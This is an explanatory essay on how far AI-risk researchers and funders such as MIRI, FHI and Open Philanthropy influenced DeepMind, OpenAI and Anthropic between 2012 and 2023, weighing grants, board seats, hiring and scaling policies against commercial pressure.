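# How much influence AI-risk researchers had over the frontier AI labs, 2012 to 2023

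## The researchers, the labs and what counts as influence

AI-risk researchers work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including human extinction. Some work in small institutes, foundations and universities, and a growing share work for the companies that build the technology. A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI systems of its time. Between 2012 and 2023, the frontier labs with the closest ties to the field were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers and lab founders went to the same conferences, took money from some of the same donors and in one case shared a house. They still disagree about how much the researchers changed what the labs did.

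### The field

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded the field's oldest organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013, when it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such a system with humane values would be a problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. Work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend is now called alignment research. The institute also recruited from LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog posts from these years. MIRI worked largely on mathematical foundations from 2013 to 2018, lost confidence in its own research programme around 2020, and now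 argues that AI development should stop.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its central subject was existential risk, the ways humanity could die out early or lose its long-term potential. Sandberg (2024), who worked there, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director and took on less relevant work to pay the bills. AI became its main concern partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that explained why a machine far more intelligent than people might do great harm. Attendees at the institute's first AI conference, in January 2011, received an early manuscript, and one speaker was Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind.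 The institute's staff reached about 40 shortly before the pandemic. The faculty it belonged to then froze its hiring, and by its own account the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has focused more on bringing people together than on doing research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set it up in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists among FLI's activities a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Nate Soares of MIRI later called the "turning point" for the interest of leading academics. The same year, FLI announced a round of research grants funded from $10 million given by Elon Musk. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in 2017, produced 23 principles for AI research. In 2023, FLI's open letter began a series of public calls for a pause in AI development.

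Much of the later money and many of the recruits came through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed it in Oxford, and Ord also worked at FHI, Bostrom's institute. In one of the movement's founding arguments, Ord showed that some treatments in poor countries do so much more good per pound than others that a careless donor could lose 99% of the possible benefit. Many in the movement came to rank efforts to improve the long-term future in the same way, and by that measure reducing a neglected risk of extinction looks like a very good use of money. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took up existential risk from FHI, and FHI in turn started to choose its topics by asking where its work would make the most difference.

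Open Philanthropy was the movement's largest funder of AI-risk work. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) puts its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion, but that total includes causes such as farm animal welfare and malaria programmes, so it is a poor guide to spending on AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years to MIRI, the field's oldest institute, and eight times as much, $30 million over three years, to OpenAI.

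### The labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google announced in January 2014 that it had bought the company, and has owned it since.

OpenAI publicly announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as its best-known backers. It was a non-profit, so its board did not answer to shareholders. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, which let it raise money from investors while the non-profit's board kept formal control.

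Anthropic was founded in 2021. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 to start it. It is a private company owned by its founders, staff and investors.

### Four periods

Timelines Wiki treats 2013 to 2022 as a single period of "mainstreaming". That suits a history of the field's reputation. Its relations with the labs changed more often, and four periods fit them better:

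- 2012 to 2014, personal ties. Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel were key funders of a small field, whose members knew some of DeepMind's founders through conferences and common acquaintances.
- 2015 to 2017, public legitimacy and the first large money. Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates spoke of AI as a danger, and Musk and then Open Philanthropy made grants on a scale that the field had not known.
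- 2018 to 2021, safety teams inside labs that were turning commercial. More of the field's technical work took place on lab payrolls, and the period ended with the departures from OpenAI that produced Anthropic.
- 2022 to 2023, mass attention. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, governments took up the subject, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and failed to keep him out.

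### Influence, access and control

Influence here means the difference between what a lab did and what it would have done without the field. Suppose a lab delays a model's release by six months after its safety researchers object. If the lab would have waited four months anyway, because the product had faults or the marketing was late, the field's influence was two months. If the lab would have waited eight months without the field, the influence was minus two months, because the field brought the release forward, perhaps by supplying a fix. The definition covers effects in either direction, whether they were good or bad.

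Measuring researchers' influence on a release date means comparing the actual date with the date the lab would have chosen if they had not objected. Only the actual date can be observed. If a lab delayed a release by six months after researchers objected, but might have waited anywhere from zero to six months anyway, the researchers' influence could be anywhere from six months to none.

Access means being able to talk to a lab's leaders or examine its systems, whether or not anything changes afterwards. Control is the power to make or block a lab's decision against its managers' wishes. Either can exist without influence. An outside tester may spend weeks with a new model and send in a report that nobody acts on. A board may have the legal power to stop a release and never use it, or approve exactly what the managers had proposed. The chance of a veto could, however, lead the managers to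 propose something milder, and then the board has had influence without voting. Influence can also exist without access or control. If an engineer reads *Superintelligence* and changes jobs because of it, the field has influenced her even if she has never met anyone in it.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI shows how access, control and influence differ in practice. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, share the oversight of safety and governance work with one other director, and visit the office about once a week. These terms gave the funder a great deal of access and a share in control, though one director cannot block anything unless others vote the same way. The funder made no claim about influence in advance. It listed, as a question for its later reviews, whether the partnership had "resulted in concrete differences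 in OpenAI's activities", which is very close to the definition of influence above.

Even Karnofsky would have found that question hard to answer. One of his aims was to encourage alignment research at OpenAI, but OpenAI had made the first approach, about funding for safety research. By the time of the grant, its staff already included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a landmark 2016 paper. According to Timelines Wiki, the lab's safety work also sped up in 2016. So OpenAI would probably have done some alignment research without Open Philanthropy's money or Karnofsky on the board, but how much is unknown.

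Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy as well as researchers at OpenAI, so they belonged to both the field and the lab. A good part of the later dispute about the field's influence depends on how people treat this overlap. If we remove only the grant, their work at OpenAI remains, and the field's influence looks small. If we remove the whole field back to 2000, including its books, its conferences and the careers people built on them, perhaps neither man works on AI safety, and perhaps OpenAI looks different or never opens. Both counterfactuals are legitimate, but they can give very different answers about the same lab in the same year. A claim that the field had "a lot" of influence or "hardly any" means little unless the person making it specifies which counterfactual they are using.

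### Channels and witnesses

The field could affect a lab through five channels. The most obvious is money, since donors and investors from the field could help start a lab or attach terms to a grant. Governance covers board seats, ethics boards and other formal powers over a company. Hiring put people who worried about catastrophe into the labs, some in senior posts. Research could change what the labs knew how to build, for safety or for profit. Outside access let independent researchers talk to the labs, test their models and criticise the labs in public. These channels often overlapped. The 2017 grant alone combined money with a board seat, and Open Philanthropy hoped it would also lead to better careers for safety researchers.

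The evidence on all five is poor, because much of what mattered happened in conversation between people who knew each other well. When Google bought DeepMind, it also set up an AI ethics board, and Timelines Wiki reports that Hassabis, Legg, Thiel and Tallinn "are believed to have been influential in the process". That may well be right, but it is a report of a belief, and the participants had little reason to publish a record of the negotiation.

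Confidentiality also limits the evidence. Companies require their staff to keep secrets, and an agreement may also forbid the people who sign it from mentioning that it exists. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, states in his profile there that he has signed no contract whose existence he cannot mention. People do not usually say this unless they suspect that others could not. One profile cannot show how common these agreements were, so a former employee's silence is hard to interpret. The person may be content, may have signed such an agreement, or may want to be hired again. Some risk researchers kept secrets too. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default, which makes it harder to tell what a lab could have learned from it.

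Nearly all the witnesses also have a stake. OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account of the 2017 grant before it was published. In it, Open Philanthropy says its full reasoning is too difficult to communicate. To its credit, it also discloses that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who would later co-found Anthropic. The best contemporary document on the field's largest early dealing with a lab therefore comes from people who had friends and family at OpenAI and were giving it $30 million. Sandberg likewise warns that his history of FHI will be neither unbiased nor complete. The institute claims on its farewell page that leading AI labs now pursue topics that once struggled for a place in a single philosophy department. The labs do pursue them, but they might have taken up the same topics on their own once their systems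 grew capable enough to need them.

Admissions by people in the field can also serve their interests. MIRI says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". An organisation that lives on donations has some reason to avoid saying so, but MIRI now campaigns for a halt, and a record of failed alternatives helps its case. A similar doubt applies to a LessWrong comment that Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* quotes and credits to "habryka, Ben Pace". The comment holds that the field's ideas and the communities around them played a substantial part in the founding of all three labs, and probably brought powerful AI closer. The writer says he would feel better about a world without the labs, though he is quite uncertain. He is expressing regret, but he is also claiming historical importance for the field. The blogger who quoted him welcomed the influence he regretted,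 so people with opposed values can agree about its size. But the blogger was reacting to the comment and brought no evidence of his own, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

More reliable evidence comes from what people did and what they wrote before they knew how things would turn out, including grant terms, company charters, votes, resignations and dated research papers. These records show access and formal power fairly well. They seldom show influence directly, because they don't show what the labs would have done without the researchers. A reader has to infer influence from timing, from comparisons between labs, or from the rare cases where the researchers and a lab's managers wanted different things and one side had to give way.

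### Three answers

People who chose to work with the labs believe that money, advice and staff from the field made the companies more careful than they would otherwise have been. They also believe this support gave alignment research a place at the companies building the most capable systems.

Sceptics reply that AI-risk researchers got meetings, jobs and a few board seats, but that commercial pressure decided what the labs did whenever safety and business interests conflicted.

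A third group, including some people in the field, believes that the influence was large and harmful, because the field's warnings, money and talent helped create the labs and sped up the technology its researchers feared.

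## The case that working with the labs gave the field influence

Supporters of working with the labs expect a handful of companies to build the most powerful AI systems, so they think the conduct of those companies matters more than anything a think tank publishes. They also think safety researchers need these companies' models and engineers, because some problems don't appear in weaker systems. Finally, they believe a colleague or director whom the managers respect can argue against a decision before it is made, while an outsider usually learns of it later and can only criticise. If all this is right, a researcher who avoids the labs on principle gives up most of her chances to affect what happens.

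### The 2017 bet on OpenAI

Open Philanthropy gave one of the fullest early statements of this view when it explained its grant to OpenAI in March 2017. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had announced the year before that AI risk would be a major priority and that the funder was placing a larger "bet" on it than on its other causes, though not necessarily in money. Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. This was general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend it on safety, and at the time most of its work went into advancing the state of the art in AI. The funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, including Karnofsky's board seat, rather than from the money.

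The funder wanted to get close to companies that were openly trying to build transformative AI, advancing the research and employing top people. By transformative AI it meant AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Another company, Vicarious, published too little for it to tell. It expected companies like these to give safety researchers somewhere to do useful work, make the subject more respectable, and help shape policy if transformative AI came near. Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI, a non-profit that took donations, was the obvious partner for a philanthropic funder.

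Open Philanthropy also said the grant was so much larger than its others on AI risk because it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important, with "far more influence over how things play out" than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also distrusted ten-year plans, and it thought a close relationship with a leading lab would be useful in more possible futures than any single line of research. The forecast about OpenAI has held up well. ChatGPT made the company famous less than six years after the grant.

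That year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, which had no frontier models, one eighth of what it gave OpenAI. It had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation then wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The review persuaded Open Philanthropy that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, but the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical.

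But the ratio of eight to one exaggerates the difference in esteem. Open Philanthropy meant its $1.25 million a year to cover about half of MIRI's budget. OpenAI's $10 million a year was roughly four times that whole budget, and MIRI could hardly have spent it. Open Philanthropy also disliked supplying too large a share of any group's income, and OpenAI had other backers. According to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, OpenAI had raised $130 million by 2019, so the grant was equal to a little under a quarter of the total. The reasons for the two grants are better evidence of Open Philanthropy's strategy than the sums are. MIRI's grant depended on persuading an expert that its ideas were good, while OpenAI's depended on whether it looked likely to build important systems under leaders who would listen. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the OpenAI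 grant hardly mentions the quality of OpenAI's safety research.

Karnofsky expected to use his weekly visits to OpenAI to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for close study of future policy problems, and for good basic research. Open Philanthropy, the funder, also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with outside groups such as FHI. The published plan relied on persuasion and mentioned no decision that Karnofsky would try to stop. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have expected a fight, as it called OpenAI's leaders highly value-aligned with itself. The two had once disagreed about openness. OpenAI had stressed spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy worried that labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. OpenAI had since moved closer to that view in its statements, and by March 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no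 clear disagreement left.

Shared goals made the partnership friendly but left less for it to change. If a lab's leaders already want what the funder wants, a director can help them do it better or sooner, and that influence is real but very hard to see. Open Philanthropy answered that the two organisations started from different assumptions and were both unsure, so each could learn from the other. It added that future disagreements wouldn't surprise it, but did not say what Karnofsky would do about them.

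Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI's staff may have affected Open Philanthropy's choice of partner as well as the partnership itself. It wrote that it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers were Karnofsky's housemates Amodei and Christiano, so some of the advice favoring OpenAI may have come from people who worked there. Supporters can fairly reply that the advice was right, and that a partnership built on persuasion needs friendships. Open Philanthropy counted the existing informal relationships as an advantage, but the same friendships could make it harder for a director to oppose OpenAI's managers.

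Open Philanthropy wrote down in advance how it would judge the grant, with informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years. It would ask whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups and how far the two organisations agreed about the risks. To assess influence, it would look for concrete differences in OpenAI's activities "and/or changes in our thinking", so the partnership could meet this test even if only Open Philanthropy had changed its mind. OpenAI could also meet the test for renewal by being a good force in its own right, whether or not Karnofsky had made any difference.

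Karnofsky defended the grant in January 2023 on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, saying that a board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. He accepted that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI probably cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have done similar work. This is the right kind of comparison, although it relies on a guess about a company that never existed. It is also a defence of OpenAI more than of the grant, since OpenAI's founders may have cared about the risks before Karnofsky arrived. A contributor to the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, who had talked to Karnofsky about it, wrote that he encouraged the leaders to spend time on safety and governance,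 but that influence on a board is hard to establish.

### Why safety research would need frontier models

Some of OpenAI's safety-minded staff went further and founded their own lab, Anthropic. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their reasons. The company believes that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes because of sudden changes that nobody predicted, and that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and in debate, two models argue while a person judges. A model that can barely follow an argument can do neither, so researchers cannot test these methods on small models. They also need to study how methods change as models grow, because their concern is future models. If those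 models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce compelling evidence of it.

Anthropic argues in a footnote that research on a model's inner workings, or on retraining it, requires developing systems in-house rather than studying another company's model through an API, the interface through which customers send text and get replies. This is a persuasive argument about the limits of an API but a weaker one for founding another company, since an existing lab could in principle give researchers deeper access or hire them. Anthropic also argues that safety research does little good unless an organisation knows how to build the results into real systems quickly.

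Anthropic admitted that its argument creates a difficult trade-off. If safety research needs the best models, safety-minded people have a reason to build them, and they may hasten the technology they fear. The company said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, meaning work on making AI systems more capable. It also said that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, choosing not to release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. If this account is accurate, and Anthropic is the only source for it, a lab gave up an early launch partly because of the field's worries.

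However, the argument usually supports keeping up with competitors. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, treats a shortage of computing power or a botched training run as a threat to the company's safety work. Safety and business reasons then support the same decision, and an observer can't tell which motivated the company.

The value of frontier research also depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic thinks its own choices matter much less if existing methods nearly suffice, and matter most if alignment is difficult but soluble. If alignment is impossible, the company would have to argue against its own product. It sees its job in that case as collecting the evidence and warning the world's institutions so that they can prevent the development of dangerous systems.

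### What someone inside could change

Most people who followed this reasoning took ordinary jobs rather than board seats. The overall recommendation in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, from June 2023, was "it's complicated". The organisation thought a leading lab could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe if it was careful, but could cause one if it was careless or unlucky. It favoured jobs in safety research, information security and writing internal policies, such as rules for testing models. It also hoped that good employees would become part of a lab's "conscience", who could complain internally, tell the public or resign if they saw something really harmful.

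80,000 Hours acknowledged that staff who weren't very senior would probably not influence many specific decisions. It advised them to spend almost all their working time on doing the job well, because criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. An employee therefore gains influence partly by making the lab more successful. 80,000 Hours told readers to avoid some jobs, including work on training large models more efficiently, unless they felt very good about the lab, and it suspected that marketing and fundraising jobs did harm. It also warned that people absorb the opinions of those around them, so a worried recruit might stop worrying without hearing a good argument for doing so. When it asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that advance capabilities, 11 replied, and their views varied.

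80,000 Hours later made its advice more cautious. Koehler (2024) wrote that events since June 2023 had made the organisation more concerned about work at frontier companies. Its rewritten guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), said that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join it. The guide still recommended some safety jobs, partly because staff may get stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than outsiders can.

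One lab could also influence another. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, described a company that develops safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy, and that attracts recruits by behaving responsibly, so that rivals have to behave better to compete for them. Such a company can also tell the public what its models do, even if its rivals don't.

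The best example from the period is the responsible scaling policy, a lab's published commitment to strengthen its safeguards as its models' measured dangerous capabilities increase. Karnofsky helped develop the idea, and Anthropic adopted such a policy in 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar frameworks within about a year. The order of events is consistent with that, but governments were pressing all three labs at the time, and the labs might have written such policies anyway.

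Karnofsky also warned against treating these policies as guarantees. He told 80,000 Hours that people who trust a company because of one governance mechanism or one scaling policy are setting themselves up for disappointment, because the company may later come to see its promise as a mistake. He would rather judge a company on many decisions taken together, and it helps that he knows Anthropic's founders extremely well. His view differs from the thinking of 2017, when a formal place in OpenAI's governance was a large part of what Open Philanthropy wanted.

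Competition is a further difficulty. Karnofsky and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, discussed the "safety tax", the staff and effort that a company devotes to safety while its rivals use theirs to keep ahead. A few years earlier, Karnofsky was not sure that any company could keep up with its competitors and still put safety first, and he still considers the worry legitimate. He answers that talented people join Anthropic because they want to take on this extra work, which gives the company some room to do it. He adds that some safety measures take much less effort after enough early work, much as solar power became cheap. He offered RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, as a possible example, but acknowledged that some critics see it as a commercial improvement rather than a contribution to safety.

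### Whether staying out would have slowed AI down

People who accept everything so far may still think that the field should have kept away from the labs, because its members also helped to build the technology. Karnofsky replies that someone else would have built it. He says too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew. He therefore rejects the idea that everybody in the race would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies.

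Wiblin objected that this might not have been true around 2019, when there were few leading labs and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, saying that a mass withdrawal ten years ago would have caused a bigger delay, but still a moderate one, because other people weren't far from noticing what AI could do. He also thought a delay would have been worth less then, since the field wasn't doing very much with its time.

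That last point matters most for the years from 2012 to 2023, and it weakens the case for Karnofsky's own side as well. If the field had little use for extra time, its members inside the labs probably weren't reducing much risk either. Karnofsky comes close to saying so. Looking back a few years, he said that almost nothing anyone could do about AI had a direct impact, and that the work consisted of raising awareness and practising good habits. On his account, the field's early presence in the labs was mostly preparation for a time when the systems would be dangerous enough for good habits to matter.

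80,000 Hours is less confident that someone else would have done the same work. It takes the high salaries and fast hiring at these companies as signs that talent is scarce. If so, recruits from the field added something to the labs' safety work that their replacements would not have, and the same is true of recruits who worked on capabilities. Supporters can't easily claim that only the safety recruits were hard to replace, unless people who cared about safety were much rarer than good engineers, which may well have been true in 2017.

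Faster progress in capabilities might even help safety in some circumstances. If researchers hold back while computing power keeps growing, they may create an overhang, meaning unused room for fast progress that a developer could later exploit suddenly. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each generation of models. 80,000 Hours took this argument seriously in 2023, but its best guess was that advancing capabilities broadly was probably harmful.

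Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. Carlsmith also moved there from Open Philanthropy, as Karnofsky had. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design Claude's character. Moves like these suggest that people who hold the view believe it enough to act on it. They also leave fewer people who know the labs well and have no stake in them.

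The economist Tyler Cowen had no such stake, and he had little sympathy for the people he called "Doomsters". Yet in an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, he called the influence of the field and the movements around it "truly remarkable" and said that people who disagreed with them should still respect it. He was responding to a claim about the founding of the labs, so his praise doesn't show that anyone made the labs more careful. He also argued that without progress in AI there is no real interest in funding AI safety. That supports doing safety work where the progress happens, but it also suggests that the labs would eventually have become interested in safety no matter who urged them to.

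### What would have to be true

The forecast that a few labs would lead is the easiest part of the case to defend. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind by 2017, and both were still among the leaders in 2023. But if either lab would not have existed, or would have grown much more slowly, without the field's money and people, then supporters of working with the labs have to take responsibility for everything that lab did, including what they tried to restrain.

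The argument about models depends on two claims about safety researchers' work at the labs. The first is that it made AI safer, rather than mainly easier to sell, which is an open question for RLHF. The second is that outsiders couldn't have done it. The best evidence on that is the experience of independent researchers who tested the labs' models.

This argument depends mostly on whether trust survives a conflict. A respected director or employee may get her way easily when the company has to give up little for safety. The harder cases, in which managers had business reasons to refuse, include DeepMind's attempts to bind Google through a safety board, the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, and disputes between safety staff and their managers, some of which ended with staff leaving.

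Supporters don't need every attempt to have worked. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his job is to find ten things to try and let nine fail embarrassingly, in case the tenth succeeds enough to make up for the rest. One failed board seat would not refute that strategy, but some other success would have to outweigh the failures and any speeding up of AI. Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours suggest RLHF and the scaling policies as examples from these years.

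## The case that the field had access but little power

Lab leaders read the field's books, talked to its researchers and hired some of them. Sceptics can accept this, along with most of what supporters say about board seats, friendships and safety teams. But they think the leaders took the field's advice mainly when it required little sacrifice, and had less freedom to follow it as their companies came to depend on investors and customers. If so, a researcher might have found it easier to get a meeting at a lab in 2023 than in 2015, but harder to change what the lab did.

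### From training costs to replaceable advisers

OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations, and by 2019 this was no longer working well. It had an excellent staff and had published impressive research. But as the journalist Kelsey Piper explained in Vox, machines that could do everything humans can do would be very expensive to build, and a non-profit could not easily raise billions.

Few organisations can provide that much money, and the most likely are large technology companies, which also own data centres. OpenAI turned to Microsoft. *OpenAI governance by force*, by the market-research firm Sacra, calls Microsoft the most influential stakeholder in OpenAI, although Microsoft owned only a minority of the for-profit arm and had no seat on the non-profit's board. Open Philanthropy had held a board seat, but its $30 million was tiny beside the roughly $13.3 billion that Sacra says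 OpenAI had raised by 2023.

Investors who want products give a lab's managers launch dates and customers to think about, so a request to wait six months is harder to grant than it would be in a research institute. Managers can listen politely to a safety adviser who objects, and if she objects too often, they can overrule her or hire someone less worried. They may do this in good faith, since a chief executive can share her fears and still believe that a lab without money can't make anything safer.

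Defenders of working with the labs would accept that costs rose, and probably that only large companies could meet them, but they would dispute the claim that investors decide what a lab builds. Founders can set terms before they take the money, as OpenAI did when it capped its investors' profits and left the non-profit's board in formal control. Microsoft also had its own reasons to fear an accident. The defenders' main objection would be that managers can't easily replace their advisers. Good safety researchers were scarce, and a lab that drove them out might lose other engineers who respected them, so a believable threat to resign gave them some power even without a vote.

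Employees who are hard to replace do not always side with the safety advisers, however. In the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, an expert on non-profit law, said that OpenAI's employees wanted Altman back in November 2023 because they all had an interest in the for-profit arm. The non-profit's original staff had moved there too, she said, which left few people to stand up for the non-profit. Chan Loui was inferring the employees' motives, and some of them may have thought that the board had behaved badly. But if she is right, outside capital also changed what the staff wanted, and their power to walk out helped the chief executive rather than the board.

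The argument fits OpenAI better than the other two labs. Google owned DeepMind from 2014, so DeepMind did not have to look for investors, though it did have to fit in with Google's plans. Anthropic's founders came from the field and already believed that AI was dangerous. The timing is also awkward for sceptics. The labs depended most on outside capital in 2023, yet that year OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy. Sceptics can answer that the dismissal failed, and that a scaling policy mostly promises future sacrifices.

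### What each side got from the board seat

There are reasons besides commercial pressure to doubt that the field got much from the labs. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a blogger, gave one in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), published within weeks of Open Philanthropy's announcement of its grant to OpenAI and two years before OpenAI had a for-profit arm. Some people had called the seat cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised it. Hoffman took the low price as a sign that the seat was expensive, because if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else from the deal, and the obvious candidate was endorsement. He also thought the grant lowered the standing of other AI-safety groups, since by his count it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other grants in the area combined.

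One of several good replies to his post came from a blogger who writes as Aceso Under Glass, and who disclosed that she was friends with the person who most strongly linked the two organisations. She asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it had money, famous founders and all the talent it wanted. She also suggested some innocent explanations. OpenAI might have been happy to give Karnofsky a seat for free, and have asked for money only so that it could refuse seats to other people. Or Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found no other group that could use that much.

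Hoffman thought the first explanation probably had a lot of truth to it, but pointed out that Karnofsky's time was valuable too. He rejected the second because Open Philanthropy had written that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. When another commenter said she had met nobody who trusted OpenAI more because of the grant, he answered that he was worried about newcomers a year later. Someone who wanted to reduce AI risk would see that effective altruism's default funder supported both OpenAI and safety groups such as MIRI, and that those groups had not clearly criticised OpenAI, and would conclude that everyone agreed.

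Hoffman also argued that if OpenAI had wanted Karnofsky's advice, it could have invited him over to talk, and Karnofsky would have given up little by going. He inferred that Open Philanthropy was paying for a position from which to give advice it thought OpenAI undervalued. That is a serious problem for a strategy of persuasion, because a director whose colleagues don't much want his opinion has to win them over before he can change anything.

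In the most damaging reply, a commenter observed that OpenAI's billion dollars was only pledged, so $30 million might be a large part of what it could actually spend. This turned out to be right. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the grant was a little under a quarter of what OpenAI had raised by 2019. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary reason to want the grant, and Hoffman's inference that it must have been after something else fails. His answer was that a large grant would substantially expand an organisation that he thought was increasing the danger. That saves his objection to the grant, but his complaint then becomes that Open Philanthropy had a real and harmful effect on OpenAI.

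A contributor to the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* later gave a simpler account of the deal, in which Altman would have loved Open Philanthropy to join but wasn't worried if it didn't. If that is accurate, OpenAI was not desperate for an endorsement or for the money. This should give supporters of the grant little reassurance, because a chief executive who doesn't mind whether a new director joins probably doesn't expect him to get in the way. The price of the seat could also have been low because a single vote carries little power, with no hidden payment involved.

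### MIRI's verdict on the labs

MIRI set a much higher standard than Open Philanthropy did. In 2017 Yudkowsky drafted a list of what a project would need before anyone could trust it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. MIRI published the draft, hardly edited, five years later. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, listed the following:

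- Trustworthy command: the people with the final say understand the danger and would act on it.
- Research closure: the project can keep dangerous discoveries to itself.
- Strong operational security: it can protect those discoveries from spies and thieves.
- Commitment to the common good: it means to use AGI for everyone's benefit.
- Alignment mindset: its people expect clever systems to go wrong in ways they haven't thought of, and put alignment first.
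- Requisite resources: it has enough money, computing power and talent to succeed.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, quoted the institute's 2017 strategy summary in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. MIRI wrote there that it did not believe any existing project met all of these conditions, though it could see ways for one to get there. It added that an adequate project would need a big enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. Both the lead and the secrecy are hard to reconcile with having investors, who would rather see a lab use its lead to win customers.

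According to the same summary, MIRI aimed to share its insights with the leading developers and was generally on good terms with them. So in 2017 MIRI had access to companies it considered unfit for the work, and it planned to give them better ideas.

However, MIRI's verdict doesn't measure influence. If the field had reduced a lab's failures from all six counts to two, it would have changed that lab a great deal, but Yudkowsky would still have called the lab inadequate. MIRI was also an unusual adviser, since even Open Philanthropy, which paid for about half its budget, was sceptical of its research. The labs' failure to follow MIRI's advice is therefore weak evidence of how they treated researchers whose work they admired.

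By 2022 MIRI's leaders had also lost faith in their own side of the plan. Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and Soares thought their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. On 1 April that year Yudkowsky announced, partly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The response *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarises his position in three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work; people should still try to improve the odds of survival; and they should think of those efforts as a way of dying with more dignity. The respondent assumed the first two were true but found the third depressing and demotivating, while recognising that other people might react differently.

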